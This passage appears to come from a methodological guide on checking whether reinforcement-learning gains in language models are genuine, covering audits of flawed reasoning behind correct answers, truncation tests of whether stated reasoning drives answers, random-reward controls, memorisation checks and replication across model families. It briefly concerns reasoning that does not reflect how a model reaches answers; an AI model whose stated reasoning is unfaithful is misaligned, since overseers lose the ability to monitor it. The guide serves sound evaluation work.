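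3. **Audit the reasoning behind correct answers.** Have people read a random sample and sort the flawed solutions by method. One bad method that recurs across many problems is a stronger warning than the same number of unrelated slips. An increase in the flawed share during training is also a concern, but it takes a fairly large sample to detect. With 100 solutions from each model, a rise from 20% to 30% is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. With 400 from each, it is more than three. Then cut the reasoning short and see whether the answers change. If they hardly do, the accuracy may still be real, but nobody should rely on the reasoning to explain or monitor the model. For agents, the audit should cover their actions as well.

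4. **Train a control with random rewards.** Keep the starting model, prompts, number of steps and algorithm the same, and put the control through the first two steps. If it achieves most of the gain, the improvement is poor evidence that the model learned from the verifier. A control that gains on the original problems but not on the changed ones points to remembered answers. Repeating both runs with several random seeds helps show whether a small difference between them is real.

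5. **Repeat the comparison in another model family.** Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math don't count as two families, because they are likely to share habits and any contaminated data. If the advantage over the random control disappears in a Llama or Olmo model, the method may depend on something particular to the first family's pretraining. A smaller gain is less worrying if the second family started with a higher score, since it had less room to improve.
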